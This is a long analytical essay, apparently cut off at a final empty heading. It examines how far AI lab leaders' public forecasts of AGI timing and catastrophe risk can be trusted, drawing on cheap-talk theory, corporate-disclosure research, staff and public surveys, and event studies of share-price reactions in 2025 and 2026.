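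The comparison is limited because stock returns are hard to predict, and lab leaders know far more about their next model than a finance chief knows about next year's market. But the finance chiefs were overconfident even though they had nothing to sell. They were answering a survey, with no customers or investors listening, about an index their answers could not move. Any effect of commercial pressure on a lab leader's forecast comes on top of this overconfidence.

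### Late forecasts and wrong ones

Keenable doesn't count a missed deadline as correct if the predicted event happens later. That is the right way to grade a deadline, but it ignores how far off the forecast was, which most listeners care about. Although Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis and Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code both count as misses, Anthropic was most of the way to Amodei's figure by the spring of 2026, while Musk's fleet hardly existed in 2020. The delay would not have harmed a student who relied on Amodei's forecast to choose a degree in 2025, but it would have harmed a lender who relied on it for a loan due that September.

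Scoring a forecast at several dates can give credit for near misses. Suppose an event happens in month fifteen. An optimist had given it a 65% chance of happening by month six, 90% by month twelve and 99% by month twenty-four, while a sceptic had given it 5% at every date. The optimist's squared errors add up to 1.23 and the sceptic's to 0.91, so the sceptic has the better (lower) score despite being wrong about whether the event would happen. Adding a check at month thirty-six raises the sceptic's total to 1.81 and hardly changes the optimist's. Which forecaster was the better guide depends on how far ahead the listener needed to look.

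The code forecast is a single case, which is too little evidence for multiplying every lab leader's date by three. Amodei's midpoint was four and a half months, and after fourteen months, about three times as long, the strict measure stood a little above 80%. But OpenAI says its research intern arrived in the month it was due.

None of these methods can yet score a p(doom), because most of the figures have no deadline and none of the existing deadlines has passed. The first deadline will probably be November 2027, for Christiano's "maybe 20 percent" chance that misaligned AI disrupts normal life within a year. If that doesn't happen, he will score 0.04 and someone who said 1% will score 0.0001. Both are excellent scores, so that outcome would do little to distinguish the two forecasters.

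If a leader had correctly predicted the date of every advance in AI capabilities, that would be some reason to trust their forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. It wouldn't show that they can predict whether superintelligence would then go catastrophically wrong, because there are no past cases to check such predictions against.

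## Why do they publish such numbers, and when is one credible?

Nobody can yet check the accuracy of a p(doom), so people tend to judge one by asking what the speaker stands to gain from it. That is usually hard to answer, because a lab leader who gives a number in an interview is speaking to investors, recruits, customers, lawmakers, rivals and the public at once, and these groups would reward different numbers.

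### What each audience rewards

| Audience | Pull on a stated date | Pull on a stated risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | earlier, because profits would arrive sooner | mostly down, though danger can suggest a powerful product |
| Recruits | earlier, because the work seems urgent | up for people who care about AI safety, down for others |
| Customers | earlier, because waiting looks costly | down |
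| Lawmakers | earlier, if the company wants them to act soon | up to win rules, down to avoid a ban |
| Rivals | either way: an early date may discourage them or make them hurry | up, if the aim is to make them more careful |
| General public | later, because people fear for their jobs | down |

The incentive to attract investors is the easiest to quantify. An investor who wants a 15% annual return would pay 66 cents today for a dollar of profit received in three years, but only 12 cents for one received in fifteen. Barfield (2025) observed in *Startups and academics clash* that predictions that AGI is close help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware and energy.

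The need to recruit can lead lab leaders to state a higher risk. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks. A founder who told such people that the risk was one in ten thousand would have given them little reason to join. A post on the movement's online forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, argues that Anthropic is still under strong pressure to appear to share their values in order to keep its staff.

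Lawmakers are a riskier audience because a lab leader can't control how they use a number. A high risk estimate supports the case for safety rules, which large companies can often afford more easily than small ones, but it also supports a ban. When Senator Bernie Sanders said in September 2026 that he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence, he argued that the people building the technology admit it could threaten humanity's future.

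The general public buys few AI shares but elects lawmakers, and companies track public opinion. At the end of 2025, Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans, including people who don't use AI, and it plans to repeat the survey regularly.

Almost every audience that can give a lab money or staff would reward it for predicting an early date, but they disagree about the stated risk. This difference affects how far a listener can trust date forecasts and risk estimates.

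### What a biased speaker can convey

Economists use the term cheap talk for a message that the speaker loses nothing by sending and that the listener can't check when it arrives. Most p(doom) figures and many AGI dates fit that description. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out what a listener can learn from cheap talk when the speaker knows more than the listener and wants something slightly different.

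Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a simple version, in which each side's loss is the square of the distance between the listener's action and the action that side prefers. To apply it here, suppose a lab leader knows when AGI will arrive, while investors know only that every date in the next twenty years is equally likely. Investors want to plan for the true date, but they know the leader wants them to plan for two years earlier.

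Exact dates from lab leaders can't stay credible. If investors believed whatever date they heard, a leader who expected AGI in ten years would say eight. Investors would learn to add two years, so the leader would say six, then investors would learn to add four, and so on.

A vague forecast can be credible. Suppose the leader says only "soon" or "later", and investors take "soon" to mean within 14 years and "later" to mean between 14 and 20. They plan for the middle of each period, which is 7 years or 17. A leader who expects AGI in exactly 14 years would like them to plan for 12, which is equally far from 7 and 17, so both words suit the leader equally well. A leader who expects AGI earlier than that does better by saying "soon", and one who expects it later does better by saying "later". The leader therefore has no reason to mislead investors, and they can safely believe either word.

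If the leader wants investors to plan *B* years too early, the dividing line between "soon" and "later" falls at 10 + 2*B* years. It is at 10 with no bias and at 18 with a bias of four years, when "later" covers only the last two years of the range. With a bias of five years, every leader says "soon", so investors learn nothing from the statement.

A speaker with a smaller bias can use more distinct messages. If *b* is the bias as a share of the whole range, a speaker can use *N* messages only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. A bias of two years in twenty allows two messages, and a bias of one year allows three. The period each message covers is longer than the next one by four times the bias, so the earliest period is the widest, and "soon" is the least informative thing a leader with an early bias can say. When Pichai said in 2025 that AGI would take a bit longer than five years, he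 was going against the usual bias towards early dates, so his forecast deserved more attention than an equally vague one of two or three years.

Unlike the speaker in this model, lab leaders have reputations and can only estimate when AGI will arrive. The exact size of their bias is also unknown. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to information that a speaker can withhold but can't falsify. Amodei's forecast about AI-written code falls between the two because it had a deadline and journalists later checked it, while a p(doom) with no deadline is very close to pure cheap talk.

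### When two audiences hear the same number

A lab leader with a strong bias and only one audience would convey no information, but a second audience can make the same leader believable. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, showed this with a model in which a speaker knows which of two things is true and two listeners each act on what they believe. Their example is a company that always wants the highest credit rating and the lowest wage demands. Neither the rating agency nor the union should believe what the company says in private, because it would tell the agency that profits are excellent and the union that they are terrible, but in public it has to tell both the same story.

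The same arithmetic applies to a leader who wants customers to think AI is safe and lawmakers to think it is dangerous. The invented figures in this table give the leader's gain from telling the truth instead of lying.

| | The danger is really high | The danger is really low |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking to customers | −2 | +2 |
| Speaking to lawmakers | +3 | −1 |
| Speaking to both in public | +1 | +1 |

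A leader speaking only to customers would always call AI safe, and one speaking only to lawmakers would always call it dangerous. When both groups are listening, the leader does better by being honest whether the danger is high or low, so both can believe what they hear. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. It depends on the two incentives being roughly balanced. If lawmakers mattered more to the leader, so that the −1 became −3, the public total when the danger is low would be −1. The leader would then always announce a high danger, and nobody would learn anything from the announcement.

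Publicity can also prevent honesty that would be possible in private, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. A referee may write a frank letter of recommendation only if the candidate will never read it. Similarly, a lab's head of safety might tell a regulator privately that the team is worried about a model, but not say so in front of customers. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov tested games with more than one audience in experiments. They found that people conveyed more where theory predicted that honesty was possible, and that adding an audience changed what the speaker communicated to the original one.

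On this reasoning, a leader's public statement about catastrophe can be more trustworthy than a public prediction of when AGI will arrive. Customers and the general public punish leaders for exaggerating the danger, but few people who could punish a leader want AGI to sound further away. The threat of punishment might make it believable that Amodei considers the risk serious, but it can't show whether he thinks the risk is 10% or 25%.

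### What companies say before they sell shares

Lang and Lundholm (2000), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings*, compared listed companies that were about to sell new shares with similar companies that weren't. Starting six months before the sale, the companies selling shares published far more about themselves, even after accounting for their performance. The increase tended to be largest when existing shareholders were selling too. But the companies made forward-looking statements no more often than before, because securities law strongly discourages such statements around a share sale.

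Judging by share prices, some of the extra publicity was hype. Shares in companies that had greatly increased their disclosure rose before the sale, fell when the companies announced it, and continued to do badly afterwards. Shares in companies that had kept their disclosure steady fell much less on the announcement and had no unusual returns later. The hype seems to have raised the price at which companies sold their shares, at the expense of the buyers.

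*Voluntary Disclosure and Information Asymmetry* explains that the restricted "quiet period" has no precise start and may begin when a company first thinks of selling shares. But AI labs spent years raising private money before any public sale. In *Equity Financing Incentive and Corporate Disclosure*, Chen, Li and Zhou (2019) argue that companies expecting to need investors have reason to disclose more even when no sale is under way, because doing so signals that they will stay transparent. A lab that raises money every year always has this incentive.

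The bias in managers' statements matters more here than the number of statements, which Lang and Lundholm counted. In *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, Rogers and Stocken (2002) measured bias by comparing managers' earnings forecasts with the earnings their companies later reported. They used only forecasts that gave a figure or a range, because investors can't easily check a remark such as "we are bullish about earnings". They also estimated how hard each company's earnings were to predict, because a biased forecast is difficult to detect when honest forecasts are often wrong.

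Where bias was hard to detect, managers of financially distressed companies were more optimistic than managers of healthy ones. A hopeful forecast could help them keep their jobs. Managers in industries dominated by a few companies were more pessimistic than those in competitive industries, and Rogers and Stocken's explanation is that gloomy forecasts discourage new competitors. In the published version of their paper, Rogers and Stocken added lawsuits and insider trading as incentives, and again found that how managers responded to an incentive depended on how easily the market could detect bias. Stocken told Knowledge at Wharton that managers who are more likely to be exposed manipulate their forecasts less.

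Forecasts made just before a company raises money are an exception. Rogers and Stocken cite earlier work by Frankel, McNichols and Wilson, who found no bias in them, apparently because the threat of a lawsuit is so strong then. Liability seems to prevent bias more reliably than conscience or reputation. But an investor who wanted to sue over a p(doom) would struggle to show that it was false.

Investors discounted good news straight away by about the right amount, but took bad news at face value and corrected for its bias only later. Rogers and Stocken found no sign that the bad news was less biased. Listeners may well make the same mistake when a chief executive warns about his own product, because a warning sounds like an admission and people assume that nobody would invent one.

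### Four explanations for the warnings

Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, thinks the warnings are marketing. He told Barfield that companies need their big investments to pay off, so they claim the technology is too dangerous for anyone else to operate and offer to carry the burden for everyone, which makes the public depend on them. This is a better argument than the common complaint that fear sells, because it explains why a company would advertise a danger in its own product. A system capable enough to end the world could presumably also do useful work such as accounting, and customers may prefer to buy it from the firm that seems most worried.

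A second explanation is regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself. A $20 million annual safety audit would be a minor expense for a company the size of Anthropic but could close a start-up. Rules that require developers to keep control of their models would also hurt companies that release models for anyone to download, because they can't recall the copies. Nvidia, led by Jensen Huang, accused Amodei of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" in a statement quoted in Lichtenberg's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (2025). The investor David Sacks, an ally of President Trump, has long accused Anthropic of using safety fears for political advantage, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026).

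Amodei rejected as an "outrageous lie" the claim that he thinks only he can build AI safely and so wants to control the industry. Anthropic replied that he has asked for a national transparency standard that would apply to Anthropic too. That doesn't fully answer the charge, since a rule can apply to everyone and still hurt small companies more. But Nvidia has its own interests, since it sells AI chips and Anthropic, in the same exchange, defended its support for export controls that limit where Nvidia can sell them.

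Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, accepts the danger but accuses Anthropic of hypocrisy. On the day of its share sale, he wrote that its leaders publicly warn that self-improving AI could cause human extinction within a decade, while privately they are "pedal to the metal" and boast to prospective investors that such AI is their "competitive advantage". In Farrell and Gibbons's terms, he accuses them of telling two audiences different stories. But the stories don't contradict each other, because a technology can be both extremely dangerous and a competitive advantage, as nuclear weapons were for the first country to have them.

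Anthropic told Nolan that it wants a "race to the top on safety", in which it shows that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. At the opening bell on 19 November, Amodei said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. This is a promise about future conduct, and it includes no test for whether the company is confident enough.

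The remaining explanation is that the leaders mean what they say. Amodei told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that his father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to about 95% only three or four years later. He said this is why he feels urgency about AI's benefits, and that he warns about the risks because "we can have such a good world if we get everything right". Those beliefs would explain why he both builds AI quickly and worries about it in public.

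CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, describes how worry about AI could lead a company to race. On this account, Anthropic is trying to reach the most capable AI it thinks it can control before anyone else does, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. CA23 thinks the plan is deeply flawed, partly because the lead will probably be less than a month. Until it paused, a company following this plan would behave exactly like one that simply wanted to win.

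### How the explanations fare against the evidence

Altman was warning about AI before he had an AI model to sell, which suggests that the warnings didn't begin as marketing. He made his remark about AI probably leading to the end of the world in 2015, before OpenAI existed. In February of that year he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. But he also ran Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and by December he was co-chairing a new lab that needed donors and researchers.

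Altman's statements since then also fit badly with the idea that warning of danger helps sell AI. By July 2026, with a vast business to protect, he was calling the odds of extinction "very low". He may have learned something reassuring, or he may have found that customers and lawmakers react badly to talk of extinction, but either way he was playing down the danger while running the company with the most famous AI product.

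Court records let us compare what leaders say in private with what they say in public. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It shows that Altman didn't express concern only in public, but he was also proposing a lab to a rich man known to fear AI. Private messages can be sales pitches too, and the parties to a lawsuit choose which ones to quote. Records of what leaders told people who could do nothing for them would be better evidence.

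Another test of credibility is whether a statement seems to hurt the speaker. Hubinger posted his estimate of more than 10% a few weeks before Anthropic's share sale. Axios reported that many people saw the post as either a terrible blunder or calculated "fear marketing". Marketing doesn't easily explain why he also said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, because the sales pitch Kersting imagines requires a seller who can handle the dangerous machine. But Hubinger runs a research team, not the company, so his candour is better evidence of his own beliefs than of Amodei's.

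The evidence for regulatory capture is mixed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged a leaked bill drafted by Anthropic to be stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, the proposal it was based on. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. The post on the effective altruism forum goes further and accuses Anthropic's leaders of lobbying to kill or weaken regulation. But a company that wanted to crush small rivals would be more likely to ask for strict rules that only it could afford. Replacing many state laws with a single federal one would suit Anthropic's competitors as well as Anthropic, so this looks more like ordinary corporate lobbying than a plot that depends on frightening people.

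A company's sacrifices can be better evidence of its beliefs than its leaders' statements. A costly signal is an act that would cost someone who didn't believe the message more than they would gain from it. Suppose delaying a model for six months costs a lab $2 billion and earns it $500 million worth of goodwill. A lab that privately saw no danger would lose $1.5 billion by delaying, so a delay would be good evidence of real concern. If the goodwill were worth $3 billion, that lab would delay too, and outsiders would learn nothing from the delay.

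Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with taking bold stands "at substantial cost", though he also finds some of its conduct deeply disappointing. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety two months before its shares began trading. That was costlier than any interview, but how costly depends on how much stock he could keep. Other people in the field now doubt the company's intentions altogether. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". If Anthropic meant its warnings mainly to win over people like these, they have partly failed.

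### Why sincere people can still be biased

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its staff and the American public many of the same questions about AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. In Anthropic's economic model, the typical staff member's answers implied that the US economy would be growing by 17.1% a year in 2030, and the typical US adult's answers implied 5.4%.

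The survey is strong evidence that early dates are not just a story chief executives tell investors. In it, 1,334 employees from every department answered an internal poll, and the researchers stress that the answers are not the company's official forecast. It is much weaker evidence about p(doom), because someone who expects a brilliant AI scientist by 2030 could hold any view of whether it would be dangerous.

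The two groups are not perfectly comparable. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박, 2026), a summary in Korean, explains that the public sample came from an online panel that people choose to join, and that its members could answer "don't know". Depending on the question, 12–21% did, and the researchers left them out. If the Nobel question was typical, 31–34% of all the adults surveyed expected such a discovery. Staff had no "don't know" option, though they could skip questions. The 1,334 staff who replied were about a quarter of a workforce that Nolan put at more than 5,000 that November, and enthusiasts may have been keener to reply. When the polling firm repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in September, the public figure had risen to 44%, but neither that rise nor the differences between the surveys comes close to closing the gap.

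A gap this large can arise without anyone being dishonest. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge, suggested to Barfield that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to work at the companies using them. Suppose, for example, that 70% of qualified engineers expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. If those who expect it are a little over four times as likely to join Anthropic as those who don't, 91% of its staff will expect it, even if no one changes their mind after joining.

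Selection also biases the forecasts of those who become lab leaders. Suppose a thousand researchers each honestly estimate when AGI will arrive, and their average is exactly right. The few who give up other careers to found AI companies will mostly be those with the earliest dates, and investors will mostly fund the most confident of them. The founders' average date will then be too early, even though every founder is sincere. Asking them whether they believe their estimates, or checking their private emails, can't reveal this bias.

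Universities may have the opposite problem. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that Barfield cites, more than three-quarters of respondents thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. Some of them presumably stayed in academia because they thought so. The survey predates the enormous progress of 2025 and 2026, and its question was about one method of reaching AGI, not how soon AGI would come.

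Staff may also be more optimistic because they have seen more of what AI can do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and that individual employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) cites the same study's finding that entry-level jobs fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hiring. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff and 26% of other American adults said it cut a task to a quarter of the usual time or less. Yet both groups connected AI doing more of their own work with higher unemployment in the same way, which suggests that they differ mainly in what they expect AI to be able to do.

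Anthropic could survey new employees on their first day and again a year later to see whether they brought their optimism with them or developed it on the job. If 91% already expected a Nobel-level discovery on their first day, working at the company did little to produce the belief. If the figure started near 60% and rose as they used the models, outsiders would have more reason to think that the staff know something the public doesn't.

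## Do share prices move when lab leaders speak?

Share prices are another guide to how seriously people take lab leaders' statements, because investors lose money if they misjudge them. AI shares fell hard on 14 September 2026, the first trading day after Amodei called for slower AI development and Altman and Musk agreed with him. The main share indices show no such reaction a few days earlier, when an estimate that AI had a more than 10% chance of causing human extinction went viral.

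### How an event study works

An event study tests whether prices moved unusually around the time a piece of news arrived. It is hard to know what the price would have done without the news. If a share falls 2% on a day when the whole market falls 2%, it has probably not reacted to anything in particular.

The researcher first fixes the moment when investors learned the news, then uses earlier trading days, often several months of them, to estimate how the share normally moves with the market. The part of the price change that this normal movement doesn't explain is the abnormal return:

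abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Beta (β) is how much the share tends to move for each 1% move in the market. Alpha (α) is the share's average return on a day when the market doesn't move, and over a single day it is usually close enough to zero to ignore.

On 14 September the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.48% and its technology sector fell 1.67%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). If technology shares have a beta of 1.3 and an alpha of zero, the market's fall accounts for 1.3 × 0.48, or about 0.62 points, and the other 1.05 points are abnormal. The beta is an assumption, but changing it makes little difference because the market hardly moved. A beta of 1 would give an abnormal fall of 1.19 points, and a beta of 1.6 would give 0.90.

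A bigger problem is that technology companies are a large part of the S&P 500. If they make up a third of its value, their fall took about 0.56 points off the index, which is more than the index lost. The rest of the index must therefore have risen by about 0.1% on average. Measured against the rest, the abnormal fall in technology was about 1.8 points, so the standard calculation probably understates it.

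### Which shares fell on 14 September

The fall was much larger among technology companies that depend on building AI than among the many that don't. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, closed 5.86% lower, and every company in it fell, according to 金融界's *费城半导体一夜暴跌近6%，AI“减速”吓崩了谁？* (2026). Teradyne, which makes machines for testing chips, lost 13.3%. Even assuming a beta of 2, the index's abnormal return was −4.9%.

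| Shares | Change on 14 September | Source |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, Palo Alto and Okta (cybersecurity) | +12% to +14% | APA |
| Communication services sector | +2.79% | Xinhua |
| Health sector | +1.35% | Xinhua |
| S&P 500 | −0.48% | Xinhua |
| Industrial sector | −1.44% | Xinhua |
| Technology sector | −1.67% | Xinhua |
| Nvidia | −3.4% | APA |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −5.86% | 金融界 |
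| SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI (Tokyo) | −10.7% | Choe |

APA's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026) reported a rise in cybersecurity shares, which is as striking as the fall in chip shares. Amodei had warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Companies that expected such attacks would presumably spend more on protection.

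A fall of 4.9% isn't extraordinary for chip shares, however, because they were extremely volatile in 2026. The index fell 15.7% over eight trading days in October (EconoTimes, *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close*, 2026) and 12.25% in early November (EconoTimes, *September Chip Sales Rise 146.8% Before Chip Index Falls 12.25%*, 2026). To judge whether an abnormal return is unusual, researchers divide it by its standard deviation on ordinary days. If that standard deviation was 2.5% for the chip index, the fall on 14 September was about two standard deviations, and falls at least that large would happen on about six days a year for no special reason.

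The size of the fall is therefore weak evidence that the lab leaders caused it, but the timing and pattern are better evidence. Chip shares were already down 6% eleven minutes after New York opened, judging by the time stamp on 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数跌6%，报11114.65点* (2026), so the cause was probably news from the weekend. Shares in three cybersecurity companies also rose by more than 10%, which few explanations other than the lab leaders' statements would account for.

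### What else happened that day

Technology shares might have fallen on Monday 14 September even if Amodei had published nothing, because investors had plenty of other bad news. Saudi Arabia had shut an important oil pipeline, the yield on 30-year US government bonds rose to 5.38%, and traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that Wednesday. Higher interest rates tend to hurt fast-growing companies most, because more of their expected profits are far in the future.

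On the previous Wednesday, 9 September, the S&P 500 also fell 0.48%, and investors had very similar worries about oil, inflation and interest rates. Oil rose by more than it did on the 14th, but industrial companies and consumer businesses such as retailers had the largest losses, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Brent oil tops 100 dollars* (2026). The next day oil jumped by more than 6%, and materials and utilities were the worst sectors, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall as higher oil prices, wholesale inflation reinforces rate-hike bets* (2026). Higher oil prices and the prospect of higher rates did not hit technology hardest on either day.

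Prices during the day on 14 September also suggest that oil did not cause most of the fall in chip shares. Oil prices lost some of their earlier gains around midday, and the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, recovered from a loss of 1.3% to close 0.56% down, but chip shares stayed almost exactly where they had been in the morning.

It is harder to tell which of the weekend's statements mattered, because investors reacted to all of them at once when the markets reopened. Amodei published his essay on the Saturday, Altman and Musk then agreed with him, and President Trump played down the need to check AI's development. Altman had also told Fortune that OpenAI would probably wait until 2027 to sell shares to the public. Choe (2026), in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*, notes that this would delay a potentially large payout for early investors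 such as SoftBank. SoftBank's 10.7% fall may therefore have had as much to do with the delay as with AI safety.

### The week an extinction estimate went viral

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on the evening of 8 September, California time, after the US markets had closed. His posts had 169 million views within five days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Hubinger replied that Coxon was right, and his reply was in the news hours before the New York markets opened on the 9th, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger's extinction estimate spread during the same week.

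Market reports that week attributed the falls to other causes. APA's *US-Börsen schließen tiefer, Ölpreis belastet weiter* (2026) blamed oil and worries about inflation and interest rates for the fall on 9 September, and ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 9/10/2026* (2026) gave similar reasons for the next day's fall. Shares had also been falling before Coxon posted. The table applies the event-study formula to the Nasdaq, again with a beta of 1.3 and an alpha of zero.

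| Date | News | S&P 500 | Nasdaq | Nasdaq's abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 Sept | Coxon's posts the night before; oil above $100 | −0.48% | −0.64% | 0.0 |
| 10 Sept | oil up again; high wholesale inflation | −0.58% | −0.65% | +0.1 |
| 11 Sept | high consumer inflation | +0.86% | +0.96% | −0.2 |
| 14 Sept | Amodei, Altman and Musk favour a slowdown | −0.48% | −0.56% | +0.1 |

The abnormal returns for the first three days are close to zero, which suggests that investors ignored the extinction estimate, but gains elsewhere in the index could have hidden a modest fall in chip shares on the 9th or 10th. This happened on 14 September, when chip shares plunged but the Nasdaq's abnormal return was close to zero.

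Technology was not one of the two worst-performing sectors on either day, so it lost less than 1.39% on the 9th and no more than 1% on the 10th. With a beta of 1.3, the abnormal fall was less than 0.8 points on the first day and no more than about 0.25 points on the second. Apple rose 3.56% on the 10th after launching a folding phone, which may have concealed some weakness in other technology shares.

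### A probability, or less spending?

More shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell on 14 September, and the companies that lost most were those that sell equipment for building AI. If investors had become more worried about extinction that day, nearly every company's shares should have fallen, since an insurer or a hospital chain would not survive it either.

Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, reports an explanation from Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson: if AI progress slows, big cloud companies such as Microsoft and Google can stop adding data centres and collect the profits from those they already have. Suppose a cloud company takes in $100 billion a year after running costs and spends $80 billion of it on construction and chips. Cutting that spending to $50 billion would raise its remaining cash from $20 billion to $50 billion, while its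 suppliers would lose $30 billion in sales. On the Monday morning, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were up and Nvidia was down more than 3%, but Amazon, which also spends heavily on data centres, fell about 1.6%.

A fairly small increase in investors' doubts about future spending can lower share prices. Suppose a chipmaker's shares are worth $100 if the construction boom continues and $50 if it stops. Investors who were certain it would continue would pay $100. If they came to see a 10% chance of it stopping, they would pay $95, or 5% less. Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at the bank UBS, took roughly this view. He told clients that the debate was a "new, significant risk factor" for chip companies even though he did not expect a fundamental slowdown, because their share prices already reflected an expectation that construction would go extremely well.

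Other analysts thought the market had overreacted. Luria himself doubted that the labs were slowing down, since none had announced a halt to training. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, argued that rivals would use any pause to catch up, which implies that they would keep buying chips. 金融界 distinguished three kinds of slowdown. Releasing models less often would only delay the commercial use of AI, but no longer increasing the computing power used to train them would weaken demand for AI chips, and cutting spending on data centres would threaten orders and profits along the whole supply chain.

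The quick recovery in chip shares fits the view that investors had feared something worse than what happened. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index was trading at 12,433 points on 23 September, down about 2% that day (每日经济新闻, *费城半导体指数日内跌2%*, 2026), which implies that it had closed the day before about 7% above its level before Amodei's essay. By then both Anthropic and OpenAI had released new models. But the recovery can't show that the essay had no lasting effect, because other news had moved prices too. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates on 16 September, and shares were steady until its chair began to speak about what would come next (Dittman, *Dow Falls 631 Points After Fed Hikes Rates*, 2026). The Nasdaq rose 1.6% the next day (24/7 Wall St., *S&P 500 Closes at 7,640 with a Solid 1.17% Gain*, 2026).

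The two September episodes don't provide a clean test of probabilities against calls for action, because the speakers also differed. Amodei, Altman and Musk can decide to buy fewer chips, unlike Hubinger. Prices should also respond only to what investors didn't already expect. The three chief executives' agreement was a surprise, but Hubinger's figure was much less of one, because Amodei and Musk had already given similar or higher figures. Even an investor who took such estimates very seriously might have seen no reason to sell on hearing another.

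The gains in cybersecurity shares also suggest that spending is not all that matters. Investors seem to have acted on Amodei's forecast about AI swarms, although he gave no probability for it. But the forecast had a deadline, and investors could easily see which companies would get more business if customers took it seriously, whereas they can't identify companies that would profit from human extinction.

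### August 2025: two causes in one week

Altman had seemed to move the market once before. In August 2025 he told reporters at a dinner that investors as a whole were "overexcited about AI" and compared the boom to the dotcom bubble of the 1990s. *Just don't call it an AI bubble* (Nusca, 2025) reports that the following Tuesday, 19 August, the Nasdaq fell 1.4%, Nvidia 3.5% and Palantir, a data-analysis company, 9.4%. The S&P 500 fell 0.7%, so with a beta of 1.3 the Nasdaq's abnormal return was about −0.5%. Palantir's would be −8% even with a beta of 2.

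In the same few days, an MIT report claimed that 95% of organisations were getting no return on their investments in generative AI. Nolan (2025), in *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of ‘bubble’ in AI*, attributed the fall partly to that report and thought Altman's remarks might have deepened it. Ives pointed instead to a long-running worry that technology shares had become too expensive. Nusca also mentioned reports from that week that Meta was considering shrinking its AI division.

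An event study can't divide the fall between these causes. It produces one abnormal return for the day, and that −0.5% could be due to Altman, to MIT, or to both in any proportion. Researchers can sometimes separate the effects of two pieces of news that should affect different companies, as with chipmakers and cybersecurity firms in September 2026. Here both were bad for the same companies because they suggested that customers and investors might have been paying too much for AI.

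The timing helps only slightly to separate the effect of Altman's remarks from that of the MIT report. He spoke late in the previous week, so investors had at least all of Monday to react before shares fell on Tuesday, which makes it less likely that his remarks alone triggered the fall. But the report may have made people take his remarks more seriously, in which case neither would have had the same effect alone.

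Altman also said at the dinner that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres, which should have been good news for Nvidia. If his comments did affect the price, investors gave more weight to his warning than to his promise. They may have thought he had an obvious reason to promise growth and much less reason to talk down the boom that was funding his company. He did not give a probability for either statement.

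### Warnings from outside the labs

Share prices also fell in early 2026 after statements by people who don't run AI labs. One fall came after the research firm Citrini published a scenario about AI's effects on the economy, and another came after the chief executive of CBRE, a commercial property company, commented on office demand. As in August 2025, the timing alone doesn't prove that the statements caused the falls.

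Citrini's document could be more useful to an investor than a p(doom), although by the standards of forecasting it was less informative, because a scenario describes one possible future without saying how likely it is. "A 25% chance things go really, really badly" gives a probability but doesn't identify which shares to sell. A scenario that follows the consequences from one industry to the next shows which companies would lose customers, and an investor can then decide how likely the scenario is and what those companies' shares are worth.

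CBRE's chief executive also has different incentives and knowledge from the head of a lab. His company makes money when businesses rent offices, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate a threat to office demand, and he knows his own customers. Amodei's 2025 warning about entry-level white-collar jobs also implied a threat to office demand, since people without office jobs don't need offices. But he was talking about workers, so investors had to infer the effect on landlords.

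### What it would take to measure the effect

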